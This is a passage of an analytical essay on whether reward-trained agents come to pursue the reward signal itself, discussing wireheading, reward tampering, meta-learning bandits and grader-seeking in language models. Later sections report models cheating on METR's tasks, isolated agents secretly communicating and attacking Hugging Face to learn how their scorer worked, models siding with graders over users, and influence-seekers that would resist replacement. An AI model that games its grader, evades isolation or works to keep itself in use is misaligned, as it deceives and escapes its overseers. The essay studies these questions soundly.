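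They illustrate the difference with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. The best strategy for a standard agent is to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding and then collect both. An agent that uses its current reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

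An agent that plans by its present standard thus protects that standard whether it is good or bad. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't. It plans as if its current reward function would keep governing its actions, so it has no reason to seek out or avoid the user. It passes the user, gets the correction and collects diamonds. A parent whose present values governed every choice would resemble the agent that avoids the user, and would resist becoming a better parent as well as a neglectful one.

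The result that an agent of this kind would only want to preserve its reward function depends on three conditions. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, it must not carry information about what will happen in the world, and it must score states of the world rather than future reward functions. These conditions can fail. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

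The most important assumption for Turner's argument is that Everitt and colleagues count any agent that optimizes a cumulative reward signal as a reinforcement-learning agent. They explicitly set aside whether a system trained with reward might end up with other aims. Their finding that a standard agent may have reason to tamper is therefore about signal planners, and is compatible with Turner's claim that training by reward often produces something else. But it gives Turner no reason to think that training would produce a function planner, since in their work the designers decide what the agent optimizes.

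### AlphaZero and Dreamer

Real systems don't always fit one type. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, has become a test case in the dispute over Turner's essay. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and a trained network estimates how good the resulting positions are.

Turner's concession about agents that mainly search for the highest reward covers a search that scores the end of each branch by the reward itself, but he denies that AlphaZero as a whole optimizes reward. One critic replies that AlphaZero does search for reward, because it chooses moves for their expected result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. According to the critic, the search combines the network's predictions with actual rewards from random games played to the end from the positions it is considering.

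The last point is wrong about AlphaZero. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, combined a network's estimates with quick games played to the end. AlphaZero dropped those games and relies on its network, except where the search reaches a position where the game is over. It is therefore a value planner for most of a game and becomes a function planner at the end, when it applies the rules of chess to a predicted final position.

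AlphaZero is never a signal planner, because its model contains only the board and the legal moves. The model leaves out the computer that records the score, so AlphaZero can't represent a plan to tamper with that computer. Winning and receiving reward always go together within the model, so the test for reward-targeting can't distinguish planning for one from planning for the other.

If the programmers started rewarding losses after training, without retraining the network or changing the search's rule for finished games, AlphaZero would still play to win. This supports Turner's description of a system that pursues what past reward taught it to pursue. The critic is still right that the search picks the moves with the highest predicted result. Whether that counts as optimizing reward depends on which of the two meanings of "predicted reward" we use, and chess gives us no way to tell them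 apart.

The Dreamer systems, including DreamerV2 and the version published in 2025, combine planning and habit differently. They train an actor on imagined sequences to seek high predicted reward, which resembles what a signal planner does. But in a real situation, the trained actor responds much as a habit agent would.

How such a system would treat the parent's device depends on its reward predictor, which has learned only from rewards the system actually received. If the system had never encountered the device, the predictor might output something like −20 for the imagined scene because the child in it is neglected. The actor would then learn in imagination to stay with the child. But if the predictor had learned enough about where reward comes from to predict 100, the actor would learn in imagination to use the device before ever touching one.

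## Does understanding the source of reward make it the goal?

A value planner may believe that the device would drive its reward signal to 100 and still score the device at −20, because it cares about the neglected child and has never learned to care about the signal. That score might change as the planner learns more about how its reward works, because it could come to see the child as one of several ways to produce the signal, and not the best one.

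### Knowing about the device, wanting it and having tried it

Knowing that the device gives reward doesn't automatically make someone want it, though someone can want it without having tried it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels more or less neutral when he imagines taking it. He points out that people get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

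In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes attributes this to two separate learning processes, one that updates beliefs and one that uses reward to edit desires. If someone tells him that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, this changes his beliefs but not his desires. If he tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, he will want to do it again.

Learning about the device changes the parent's beliefs. This can change what the parent does, but only by connecting the device to something the parent already values, such as a cure for the child's fever. The parent might also already value reward itself.

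Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a desire for reward alongside other desires, from a strong one, which would put reward above everything else. To want reward, a person needs a concept of it, which for Byrnes can be as simple as "feeling good", and credit assignment must have attached value to that concept. Byrnes thinks agents automatically avoid the strong drive, because it is enough for credit assignment to have attached value to something else once. The weak drive is much harder to avoid, and he suspects that nearly everyone has it.

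Whether a weak drive is harmless depends on how large a signal the agent can get. A parent who values each point of the signal at 0.1, on top of their other values, still refuses a device that gives 100. If the device gave 1,000 instead, using it would score −20 + 100 = 80, against 5.5 for nursing the child. The parent's values are the same in both cases. Understanding its reward system could therefore matter a lot for an agent with a weak drive, because the agent may find out how to turn the signal up much further. The limit on how fast neurons can fire presumably caps the signal in a brain, while a number in a computer's memory can go much higher.

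### The button and the wire

In 2025, Byrnes and a commenter argued about self-knowledge in the comments on his post *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The post replies to David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience. The commenter imagined offering a mathematician a drug that would make them feel they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The mathematician would probably refuse. People learn by natural processes, so some combination of learning methods must produce agents that refuse, and the commenter wanted to know which.

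Byrnes answered with the example of a much simpler agent, which gets a reward of 1 whenever a big red button on the wall is pressed. The agent can see the button, so it will probably come to want the button pressed, and may try to seize control of it. Shorting the wire behind the wall would produce the same reward, but Byrnes doesn't think the agent would necessarily want to break open the wall to do it. He thinks agents mostly come to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward.

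The commenter found this brittle. A very simple agent would be happy with videos of the button being pressed, since they look the same as real presses. A smarter agent would care about the real button. An agent slightly smarter than that would notice that a wire runs from the button to the agent's own reward circuit. Designers would need an agent clever enough to care about the real button but not clever enough to notice the wire.

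Byrnes replied that his agent already knows how buttons work. When it considers shorting the wire, it scores the plan with its present value function, which no experience of shorting the wire has changed. The plan scores badly because it would destroy what the agent values most and also make the agent stop caring about it. Byrnes agrees that wireheading is an attractor, since an agent that tries it will want to do it again. But he doesn't think anyone can get hooked on a drug just by deeply understanding how it works.

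Byrnes seems right that a belief about the wire gives the agent a reason to short it only if the agent values something that shorting it would cause. If the agent only wants the button pressed, becoming smarter makes it better at getting the button pressed.

His answer to the problem of the videos creates a difficulty for his own view. He says that an agent that keeps learning would watch a video, get no reward and conclude that the video isn't the real thing. He compares the agent to a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she has always liked, finds that it no longer feels good, and stops listening to it. But the same kind of lesson could shift the agent's attachment from the button to the wire. If the wire sometimes came loose, the agent would press the button, get nothing, and learn that pressing the button isn't the real thing either unless the wire is intact. The agent's attachment to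 the button is therefore safe partly because, in its experience, pressing the button has always brought the reward. A parent would face a similar test if months of exhaustion took away all the reward of looking after the child.

The commenter also asked whether it matters when the agent learns about the wire. Byrnes's "finders keepers" rule suggests that it does, since a button that already predicts the reward leaves no credit for the wire. But if the agent is thinking about both from the first reward, they share the credit and end up with 0.5 each. Pressing the button still scores 1, because it also sends current through the wire, but shorting the wire now scores 0.5. The agent prefers the button while it has one and shorts the wire if someone takes the button away. This only happens if the agent is thinking about the wire when rewards arrive, and not if it merely knows about it.

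Another commenter under the post finds it plausible that people will want to wirehead once they have reflected enough. The commenter gives two reasons for refusing now: further thought may reveal a good reason never to do it, and someone who waits may be able to wirehead better and for longer. They expect both reasons to stop applying eventually. The parent, however, refuses because no one would look after the child. A parent might accept the device once a trustworthy nurse was there to do so, but this would show only an ordinary weak drive for reward, and the parent would still be putting the child first.

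### Did evolution do the work?

The first commenter argued instead that learning within a lifetime can't fully explain why smart people refuse cocaine, and that evolution made people care about what really happens. Evolution also works by trial and error, but it continues after individual creatures die, so it can produce behavior that no individual would survive learning. In the commenter's example, two buttons each make a rabbit disappear and give you a pill that makes you forget pressing them, but one makes the rabbit disappear painfully. You'll feel the same afterwards either way, but you still care which button you press. On this view, an agent that had only its own reward learning would be drawn towards wireheading.

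If the commenter is right, Turner's argument loses its first premise, that people learn most of their values from reward during their lives. Byrnes replies that evolution shapes some behaviour through reward learning. Falling off a cliff often kills people, so they inherit a fear of heights, and from that fear they learn flexible ways to avoid edges. He accepts that some behaviour, such as vomiting, doesn't need to be learned this way. For cases like the rabbit, he appeals to rewards that depend on what a person is thinking when they choose.

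Evolution could have shaped human learning so that people form attachments to one another more readily than to their own feelings, even though it can't have prepared them for electrodes or this particular device, or determined in advance which child a parent would love. In that case, the parent's refusal would be evidence about that kind of reward learning but might be weak evidence about other kinds.

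Another critic of Turner makes this point using probabilities. The critic thinks people would still be fairly likely to care about the world even if most reward learners cared about reward, because evolution can be selective about which learning process it uses. As an invented example, suppose this probability is 0.8, compared with 0.95 if most reward learners don't care about reward. Observing that people care about the world should then multiply the odds in Turner's favour by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. If the first probability were 0.1, it would multiply them by 9.5. The strength of the human evidence therefore depends heavily on which learning processes evolution could select.

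### After the first night

The parent can rely on their current value function to reject the device only as long as that function doesn't change. Suppose someone connects the parent to the device for a night without asking. The parent in the earlier example values using the device at 0 and a neglected child at −20, and so predicts a reward of −20. The reward signal is 100, so the error is 120. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 12 to the value of each feature present, the device and the neglect. A second night raises both values again, but by less, because the error is smaller.

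| Nights on the device | Error that night | Value of the device | Value of neglect | Score for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 1 | 120 | 12 | −8 | 4 |
| 2 | 96 | 21.6 | 1.6 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 29.3 | 9.3 | 38.6 |

Nursing the child still scores 5. After one night, the parent prefers nursing by 5 to 4. After two nights, the parent chooses the device by a wide margin and no longer minds neglect. After three nights, neglect alone scores 9.3, so the parent would neglect the child even if the device were broken.

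This result depends on several simplifications, most importantly that both features get equal credit. If all the credit went to the device, neglect would stay at −20. The parent would still choose the device after three nights, by 12.5 to 5, but would hate what it did to the child. This is closer to the case of the woman with the electrode in her thalamus, who begged others to limit her access to it.

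In the example, the parent also neglects the child only while using the device. If the parent neglected the child without it, the signal would be −20 and the parent would start to mind neglect again. The device also keeps the signal at exactly 100, so guilt can't reduce it, and the values of the two features are added together. At a learning rate of 0.01, the parent would need twelve nights instead of two before preferring the device.

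Finally, the parent has no other source of motivation. Addicts often say that they want to stop wanting the drug. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes explains that the drug's appeal is only one of many competing preferences, which arise from people's many innate drives. He adds that a designer who wanted an AI to care only about a reward button should first remove its other drives, and the parent in the table has effectively had theirs removed.

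These changes came from using the device, and a parent who had no idea what it was would have gone through the same ones. Even a perfect understanding of the device would not have produced any of them if the parent had never used it.

### Desires that keep moving towards reward

Byrnes expects learning to push an agent's desires in a worrying direction even without a device. He argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the two learning processes together make desires match the reward function ever more closely and that, in the extreme limit, the agent maximizes it. If the reward function has flaws, the agent will tend to find and exploit them, and wireheading is a special case of this. For example, if human approval is part of the reward function, the agent may learn to force people to approve.

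This is consistent with what he told the commenter, because there he denied that knowledge changes desires, and here he describes how experience changes them. He assumes that the agent never stops learning. Whenever it does something unfamiliar, it gets a reward, its value function changes, and the situation is no longer unfamiliar. He notes two exceptions: actions that can't be undone and situations that the agent deliberately never enters. The parent's continued refusal depends on the second.

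It is less clear how far such drift would take a parent. Raising a child for twenty years provides a great many updates, but they push the parent towards wanting whatever the inherited reward circuitry responds to, which may be very different from wanting the reward signal itself. If the circuitry responds to smiles, a parent who drifted a long way would probably start giving the child sweets to get smiles long before they considered stimulating the circuitry directly with electrodes. Giving the sweets would still be a failure of care, because they would harm the child's teeth.

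Stopping all updates after a certain time wouldn't solve the problem either. Byrnes thinks that if an agent's desires stop changing too early, they will fit its designers' intentions badly. He favours looking for ways to prevent some updates and allow others, but says he has no plan for doing this.

### Staying away on purpose

An agent can also prevent updates itself. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", which means avoiding situations because they would change one's desires. An agent must understand itself and look ahead to do this, so here self-knowledge helps it keep its existing aims.

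A parent who worked out the table above before touching the device would see that after two nights they would no longer mind neglecting the child. They would judge that future by their present values, under which a neglected child is still worth −20, so they would have even more reason to refuse. Some people go further and, as Byrnes describes it, essentially edit their own reward function to agree with their value function. His examples are alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

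A participant in the debate over Turner's essay argues that any capable agent will need this kind of foresight anyway, because it has to decide, without trying it first, not to drop an anvil on its head. The same ability would let it decide not to try cocaine.

But avoidance works only if the agent recognizes the danger in time, and the first exposure may look harmless. Suppose the parent uses the device for five minutes on an evening when the child is asleep and well. An ordinary evening is worth 5, the device again gives 100, and this time all the credit for the difference goes to the device. After three such evenings the device is worth about 25.7. Using it while neglecting a sick child then scores 5.7, which is more than the 5 for nursing. The parent has not neglected the child on any of these evenings, and would have seen no reason to refuse the device by looking only at its effects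 that evening.

The agent must also want to keep its desires as they are. Byrnes describes a man years into a campaign to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed. An agent that cares about the distant future will usually have a similar reason to protect its desires, but Byrnes calls this a very strong default, not a certainty. People are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and think of themselves as older and wiser. A parent who mostly wanted a quiet evening would have much less reason to worry about what the device might do to them.

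Avoidance protects bad desires, such as a parent's attachment to the mere sight of a smile, as well as good ones. Byrnes adds that the desires an agent locks in may depend on the order in which it acquired them, its training environment, and perhaps even the random numbers used in training.

Byrnes is more worried that the concepts behind a desire can shift as an agent learns. Suppose the device becomes cheap and safe, and somebody offers one to the child as well. The parent's idea of the child's welfare never had to settle whether a child who spends life on the device is doing well. Byrnes expects a person in this situation to keep consulting their social instincts until they reach a view. He thinks an AI without those instincts might form a preference almost at random, or end up indifferent. An agent could therefore end up promoting direct reward for others without wanting any for itself,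 because it had decided that this was what caring for someone meant.

### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their planner has to work out from its past rewards what produces reward, and then it plans to get more. It doesn't have settled values for things in the world.

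In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and because the camera has always pointed at the box, the data fit both explanations equally well. But the agent can test them by putting a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up to 1, it has learned that its reward depends only on what the camera sees. It then has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from taking it away.

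The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the second explanation is very unlikely. Suppose the box usually shows 0.5, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it loses at most one step's reward by testing. If the camera's view is what matters, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on each of the remaining 999 steps. If that explanation has probability p, the expected gain is 499.5p, which is more than the possible loss of 0.5 when p is above about 0.1%.

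Cohen and Hutter argue in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Bengio and colleagues build on the result in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They suggest that an AI that never had a chance to tamper with its reward during training might later reinterpret its past rewards as coming from the reward mechanism, and behave very differently once it could take control of that mechanism. They compare this to training a bear with fish, where the person handing over the fish is the mechanism.

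A reinterpretation like this would change a value planner's beliefs without changing its aim. Plenty of parents believe that their love depends on brain circuitry that evolved to keep children alive, and they still get up at night to care for their children. The reinterpretation changes an agent's aim only if the aim was already "whatever has been giving me reward" and the agent still had to find out what that was. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent has an aim like that, but the parent seems not to. The table below compares the parent with this assumption and the other main assumptions of their argument.

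| Assumption | Does it fit a caring parent? |
|---|---|
| The agent plans for long-run reward, whatever turns out to produce it | No, the parent plans for the child |
| It can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person can | Yes |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | Partly, but the parent gains little from learning what the device does to the signal |
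| It has no strong bias against the explanation that involves the sensor | Probably not, since the attachment came before any idea of reward circuitry |
| Testing the two explanations costs little, whichever is true | No, the child goes untended and the test may change the parent's values |
| With a wide enough range of actions, it can probably find a way to intervene | Partly, since drugs exist but the brain is hard to reach safely |
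| It can probably beat less capable agents that try to stop it | This doesn't matter to a parent who refuses |

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption that an agent has a wide range of actions fails for systems that can do only a few simple things, but that internet access could give an advanced AI many complex options.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make assumptions about what the agent wants and what it would lose by running a test, and the parent doesn't meet them. So the parent's refusal doesn't refute their argument, and their argument gives no reason to expect the parent's care to collapse. Whether a trained machine would be more like the parent or their agent depends on what training teaches it to value, which they take as given. A machine might well lose less by running the test than a parent would, since it may be able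 to try it on a copy of itself.

### Agents that are good at finding things

Much of the parent's protection comes from never having used the device, but a commenter on Turner's original essay doubts that capable agents will avoid such things for long. The commenter expects powerful AI to need a world model and creative exploration, because useful rewards are too rare to find by blind trial and error. An agent good at making creative leaps would also be more likely to arrive at something like wireheading. Even people who aren't especially creative keep finding inventive ways to wirehead themselves, despite the effort societies put into discouraging them. The human brain is also messy and difficult to wirehead, and attempts often damage the person's abilities. The commenter doesn't expect the same kind of damage in machines.

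This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on inexperience alone. It has less force against a value planner, because thinking of the device isn't the same as using it. A parent who thought of the device would still score it at −20. To choose it over nursing, they would have to value trying something new at more than 25. Whether a capable agent would value novelty that much depends on how creative exploration works, which the commenter admits they mostly don't understand. Turner wrote in the essay that we can't rule out agents that value reward strongly, but that they aren't inevitable.

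## Can model-free training produce an agent that pursues reward?

Turner's case is strongest for training methods like REINFORCE, which have no model of the world and use reward only as a multiplier. But the network that such a method trains may contain a model of its own. The pseudonymous AI writer Gwern Branwen objects to Turner's case on these grounds, arguing that a model-free method can build a planner inside the network, and that the planner can aim at reward even though the method doesn't. One of his examples is evolution, which can't plan or picture the future but produced people who can.

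If Gwern is right, Turner can't defend his claim by limiting it to model-free training, because the training method doesn't determine what the trained network pursues.

### A slot machine with two arms

Gwern's example is a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers. The left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0. A small network with no memory chooses between them, and REINFORCE trains it until it nearly always pulls left. Then someone stops the training and swaps the payoffs. The network keeps pulling left, because without memory or further training, the new payoffs can't change its choice.

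Even if training resumes, the network adapts slowly. Suppose it pulls left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is its only adjustable number, and p is 0.99 when the payoffs swap. Since a reward of zero changes nothing in REINFORCE, the network learns only from the one pull in a hundred that goes right. The average change per pull is

Δθ = −α p(1 − p)

With a step size α of 0.1, that is about −0.001 at first. θ takes roughly 1,100 pulls to fall from 4.6 to 0, the point at which the network pulls both arms equally often. This network fits Turner's description well, since past reward gave it a tendency that persists after the reward stops.

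Gwern then replaces it with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and feeds it a history of its rewards. The network trains by the same method on a machine whose payoffs sometimes swap. After training, its weights (the numbers that training changes) stay frozen. When the payoffs swap again, the network pulls the wrong arm a few times (five in Gwern's illustration), gets nothing, and moves to the other arm.

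A gambler who calculates the odds could also need five failures before switching arms. Suppose the good arm pays 75% of the time, the bad arm pays 25% of the time, and the gambler starts with a 1% suspicion that the arms have swapped, or odds of 1 to 99. A failure is three times as likely on the bad arm, so each failure triples the odds of a swap. After four failures the odds are 81 to 99, and the old arm is still the better bet. After five they are 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%, and the gambler should switch. A network that switches after five failures behaves as if it had done this calculation, whether or not it did.

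### Networks that learn with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network like this in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The network was recurrent, received its last action and last reward as inputs, and was trained with a model-free actor-critic method on 20,000 two-armed bandits, each with new odds and 100 pulls. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits. Averaged over the five best of 100 training set-ups, it lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard methods designed for such problems, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. Without the reward input, it did no better than chance.

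They also tried bandits whose odds changed during play, quickly in some games and slowly in others. The network adjusted to this too, giving recent rewards more weight when the odds changed quickly.

Another of their experiments looks more like planning. In each game, the network had five pulls on a machine with eleven arms. One arm gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1, and the arm that gave 5 changed from game to game. The last arm gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. Pulling it first earned 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a random pull among the others. The network learned to pull it first anyway and then used its other four pulls on the best arm, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one until it found the best one would have averaged 11.

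Wang and colleagues also gave a network a version of the two-step task that Daw and colleagues used with people. The network was trained with a model-free method, but its choices showed the pattern researchers usually take as a sign of model-based choice. Wang and colleagues warn that the pattern has other possible explanations.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) developed the same idea, using a slow learning algorithm to train a network that acts as a fast one. On new problems, the trained network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with performance guarantees. Gwern goes further and describes the recurrent network as having learned the equivalent of a Bayesian model of its environment, which it updates correctly on new evidence. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a network trained in this way approximates the best possible Bayesian policy if it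 is flexible enough and training finds the best setting of its weights. Real training may fall short of that, but the experiments are enough to establish Gwern's main point that a model-free method can produce a network that learns from reward by a different method.

### Using reward and wanting it

Gwern concludes that the recurrent network optimizes reward. In one sense it clearly does, since it uses its reward history to find the arm that yields reward. But it doesn't follow that the network would choose reward over the outcome that used to produce it.

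Suppose a parent hums to calm a baby. The humming stops working, and after five bad evenings the parent tries rocking instead. The parent has responded to feedback just as the recurrent network did. If the parent is rewarded only when the baby settles, we can't tell from the switch whether the parent wanted the reward or a calm baby.

A pull on the bandit produces only a reward, so the network has no other outcome to prefer, such as a baby's welfare. The switch also doesn't prove that the network plans. Gwern points out that a one-line rule could replace the network once the problem is solved: repeat the last action if recent rewards add up to enough, and otherwise change arms. Such a rule uses reward but has no model of the machine and no goal.

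A better test would add an outcome besides reward. Throughout training, the rewarded arm would also light a lamp. After the weights are frozen, one arm would light the lamp but give a reward input of 0, and the other would leave the lamp dark but give a reward input of 1. A network that settles on the second arm is following its reward input rather than the lamp.

To count as reward-targeting, though, an agent must understand both options before it chooses. Gwern notes that a network could learn to use an extra input that indicates which arm will give reward, and could then switch arms without a single failed pull. The test could use a similar input to indicate which arm will light the lamp and which will give reward. If the network reliably chose reward from the first pull, across many new arrangements, it would have passed something close to the strict test.

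It would still be unclear whether the network was pursuing the reward signal or only the reading of it that the network receives as input. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the reward number goes both to the network as an input and to the algorithm that adjusts its weights. Only the second use matches the definition of the reward signal, and it stops when the weights are frozen. To tell which the network pursues, an experimenter could switch training back on and offer one arm that changes only the reading and another that changes only the number used for training. The network's first few choices would be the most informative, because later ones would reflect the new training.

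Gwern's example shows that training will favour attention to reward when an agent needs information about reward to do well. In the bandit, the right arm changes from game to game and only past rewards reveal it, so a network that ignores them can't beat chance. Turner's cleaning robot can see the trash, so it could do its job without information about reward. An agent that must work out what people want in many unfamiliar tasks often faces a problem more like the bandit.

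### Thoughts about reward that come from reading

Language models raise a more direct problem for Turner. Before any reward training, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about rewards, tests and the training of AI systems. In 2025 Turner added a note to his essay saying he hadn't understood that this early training could give a model thoughts about reward. He now accepts that training on human feedback may well strengthen those thoughts, and says that whether it does is an empirical question.

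This weakens his explanation that credit assignment strengthens thoughts about other things. The explanation assumed that thoughts about reward would be absent, or too rare to matter, when rewards began to arrive, but a language model may have them from the start. This problem doesn't depend on planning or a change of algorithm.

A small calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a model begins each task by asking itself either what the user wants or what the grader will check. Asking about the grader earns a reward of 1 in 80% of attempts and asking about the user earns it in 60%, perhaps because the grader has flaws. If x is the probability of asking about the grader, and a single number θ sets x in the same way as before, REINFORCE changes θ on average by

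Δθ = α x(1 − x)(0.8 − 0.6)

With α at 0.1 and x starting at 10%, the model generates questions about the grader half the time after about 660 attempts. If x starts at one in a million, reaching half takes about 50 million attempts. For a learner with no concept of reward, x is effectively zero, so the formula gives no change.

Because of the bracketed term, the average push would be zero if both questions earned reward equally often. Training would then not favour thoughts about the grader over thoughts about the user. This supports Turner's older point that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activity.

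Even if training strengthens a model's thoughts about the grader, the model need not come to value reward for its own sake. A student who asks what will be on the exam may want a good mark for its own sake, or may want to learn medicine and need the mark to do so. Turner can still argue that the model will mostly come to value other things, but he can no longer rely on reward being absent from the thoughts that training strengthens.

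### What language models do with graders

A language model that exploits a flawed grader might value the reward signal, value doing well at the task as the grader scores it, or simply have a habit that earned reward in training. These possibilities often lead to the same behaviour, but they should lead to different behaviour in two situations.

| Motive | The model learns that the grader now rewards something else | Someone offers the model direct control of its reward, with the task left undone |
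|---|---|---|
| Valuing the reward signal | It changes what it does | It accepts |
| Valuing a good score on the task | It changes what it does | It declines, unless it counts a number it sets itself as a good score |
| A learned habit | It carries on as before | It ignores the offer, unless the offer resembles something from training |

Most evidence of cheating comes from neither situation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, gave software tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids.

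The cheating was common enough to make METR's measurement unreliable. METR estimates the task length, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model fails half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

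All three motives fit this result. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. This could be because certain words trigger a habit, or because the model takes them as clues about what the scorer will accept. METR was mainly measuring what the model could do and did not try to establish why it cheated.

An incident in July 2026 provides more evidence about motive. During a security test at OpenAI, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and many then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' shared message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

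Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already found a forbidden way to produce the correct answers. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the answers alone would have earned full marks. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

This behavior is easier to explain if the agents valued a good score than if they wanted to do the task as set. It would also make sense if they valued the reward signal and expected the score to determine it. A narrow habit is a poor explanation for days of improvised work, though a broad habit of persisting until a test passes might have contributed.

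Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which is harder to explain by a desire for their own reward. The sacrifice was often small, because the recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. A researcher also mentioned that the agents had received some training in working together, so helping may have been a learned habit. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and expect that some errors remain. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

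Højmark and colleagues did create the first situation in the table. Besides the choice about breaking a promise, their invented documents covered trivial choices such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. In one set the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and in the other set the preferences are swapped. The basic measure is

gap = R(grader: double, users: single) − R(grader: single, users: double)

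where R is the share of programs that mostly use double quotes. A fixed habit gives a gap near zero. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users.

The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model that switched to double quotes might have been trying to please users.

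They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the o3 training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. The gaps for pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

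The choice about the promise showed a similar change. The late checkpoint broke the promise at rates of 87% and 9%, compared with 40% and 24% for an early checkpoint. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so it mostly kept the promise only after seeing documents that said the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to exploit flawed graders. For one coding choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points. They also cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and others in which training on open cheating increased misbehaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The effects of such training seem to spread beyond the tricks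 it rewards.

A narrow habit can't explain why new information about a grader changes which quotation marks a model uses. But the model may have a broader habit of working out what the grader will score highly and doing it. It would then be much like the recurrent network, which has learned to use reward information without necessarily wanting reward. The results also fit a model that values the reward signal or a good score, or one that seeks the grader's approval to protect some other aim.

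Looking inside a model can help show whether it represents the grader. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. REINFORCE doesn't require a network to represent anything about reward, but this model's representation of the grader was helping it get more reward.

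### An honest offer of reward

None of these experiments created the second situation in the table, in which a model can get reward without doing the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes an "honest test" that would create it. Developers would truthfully offer an AI full control of its own weights and training in an isolated environment, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence of reward-targeting than cheating on a task, especially if the AI understood that developers would then try to remove the tendency.

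Refusing would be harder to interpret, because an AI might pursue something close to reward instead. Redwood calls the wider group "fitness-seekers". They pursue whatever leads training to select their behaviour, or something very near it. One kind wants reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its present action:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

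Here r₀ is the immediate reward. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so these two kinds of agent behave alike in training.

A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants developers to keep using it and would give up reward for that. It would refuse the honest offer, since accepting might lead developers to replace it. An AI that cared about its users might also refuse. The test therefore can't establish that an AI has learned to care, even when it rules out a strong desire for immediate reward.

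Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are plausible but far from certain to arise, and expects real motives to be mixed. It doesn't count a model as a fitness-seeker if the model has only learned a particular trick, such as writing in the expected answer to a faulty test. The argument is conceptual and doesn't show how common any of these motives is.

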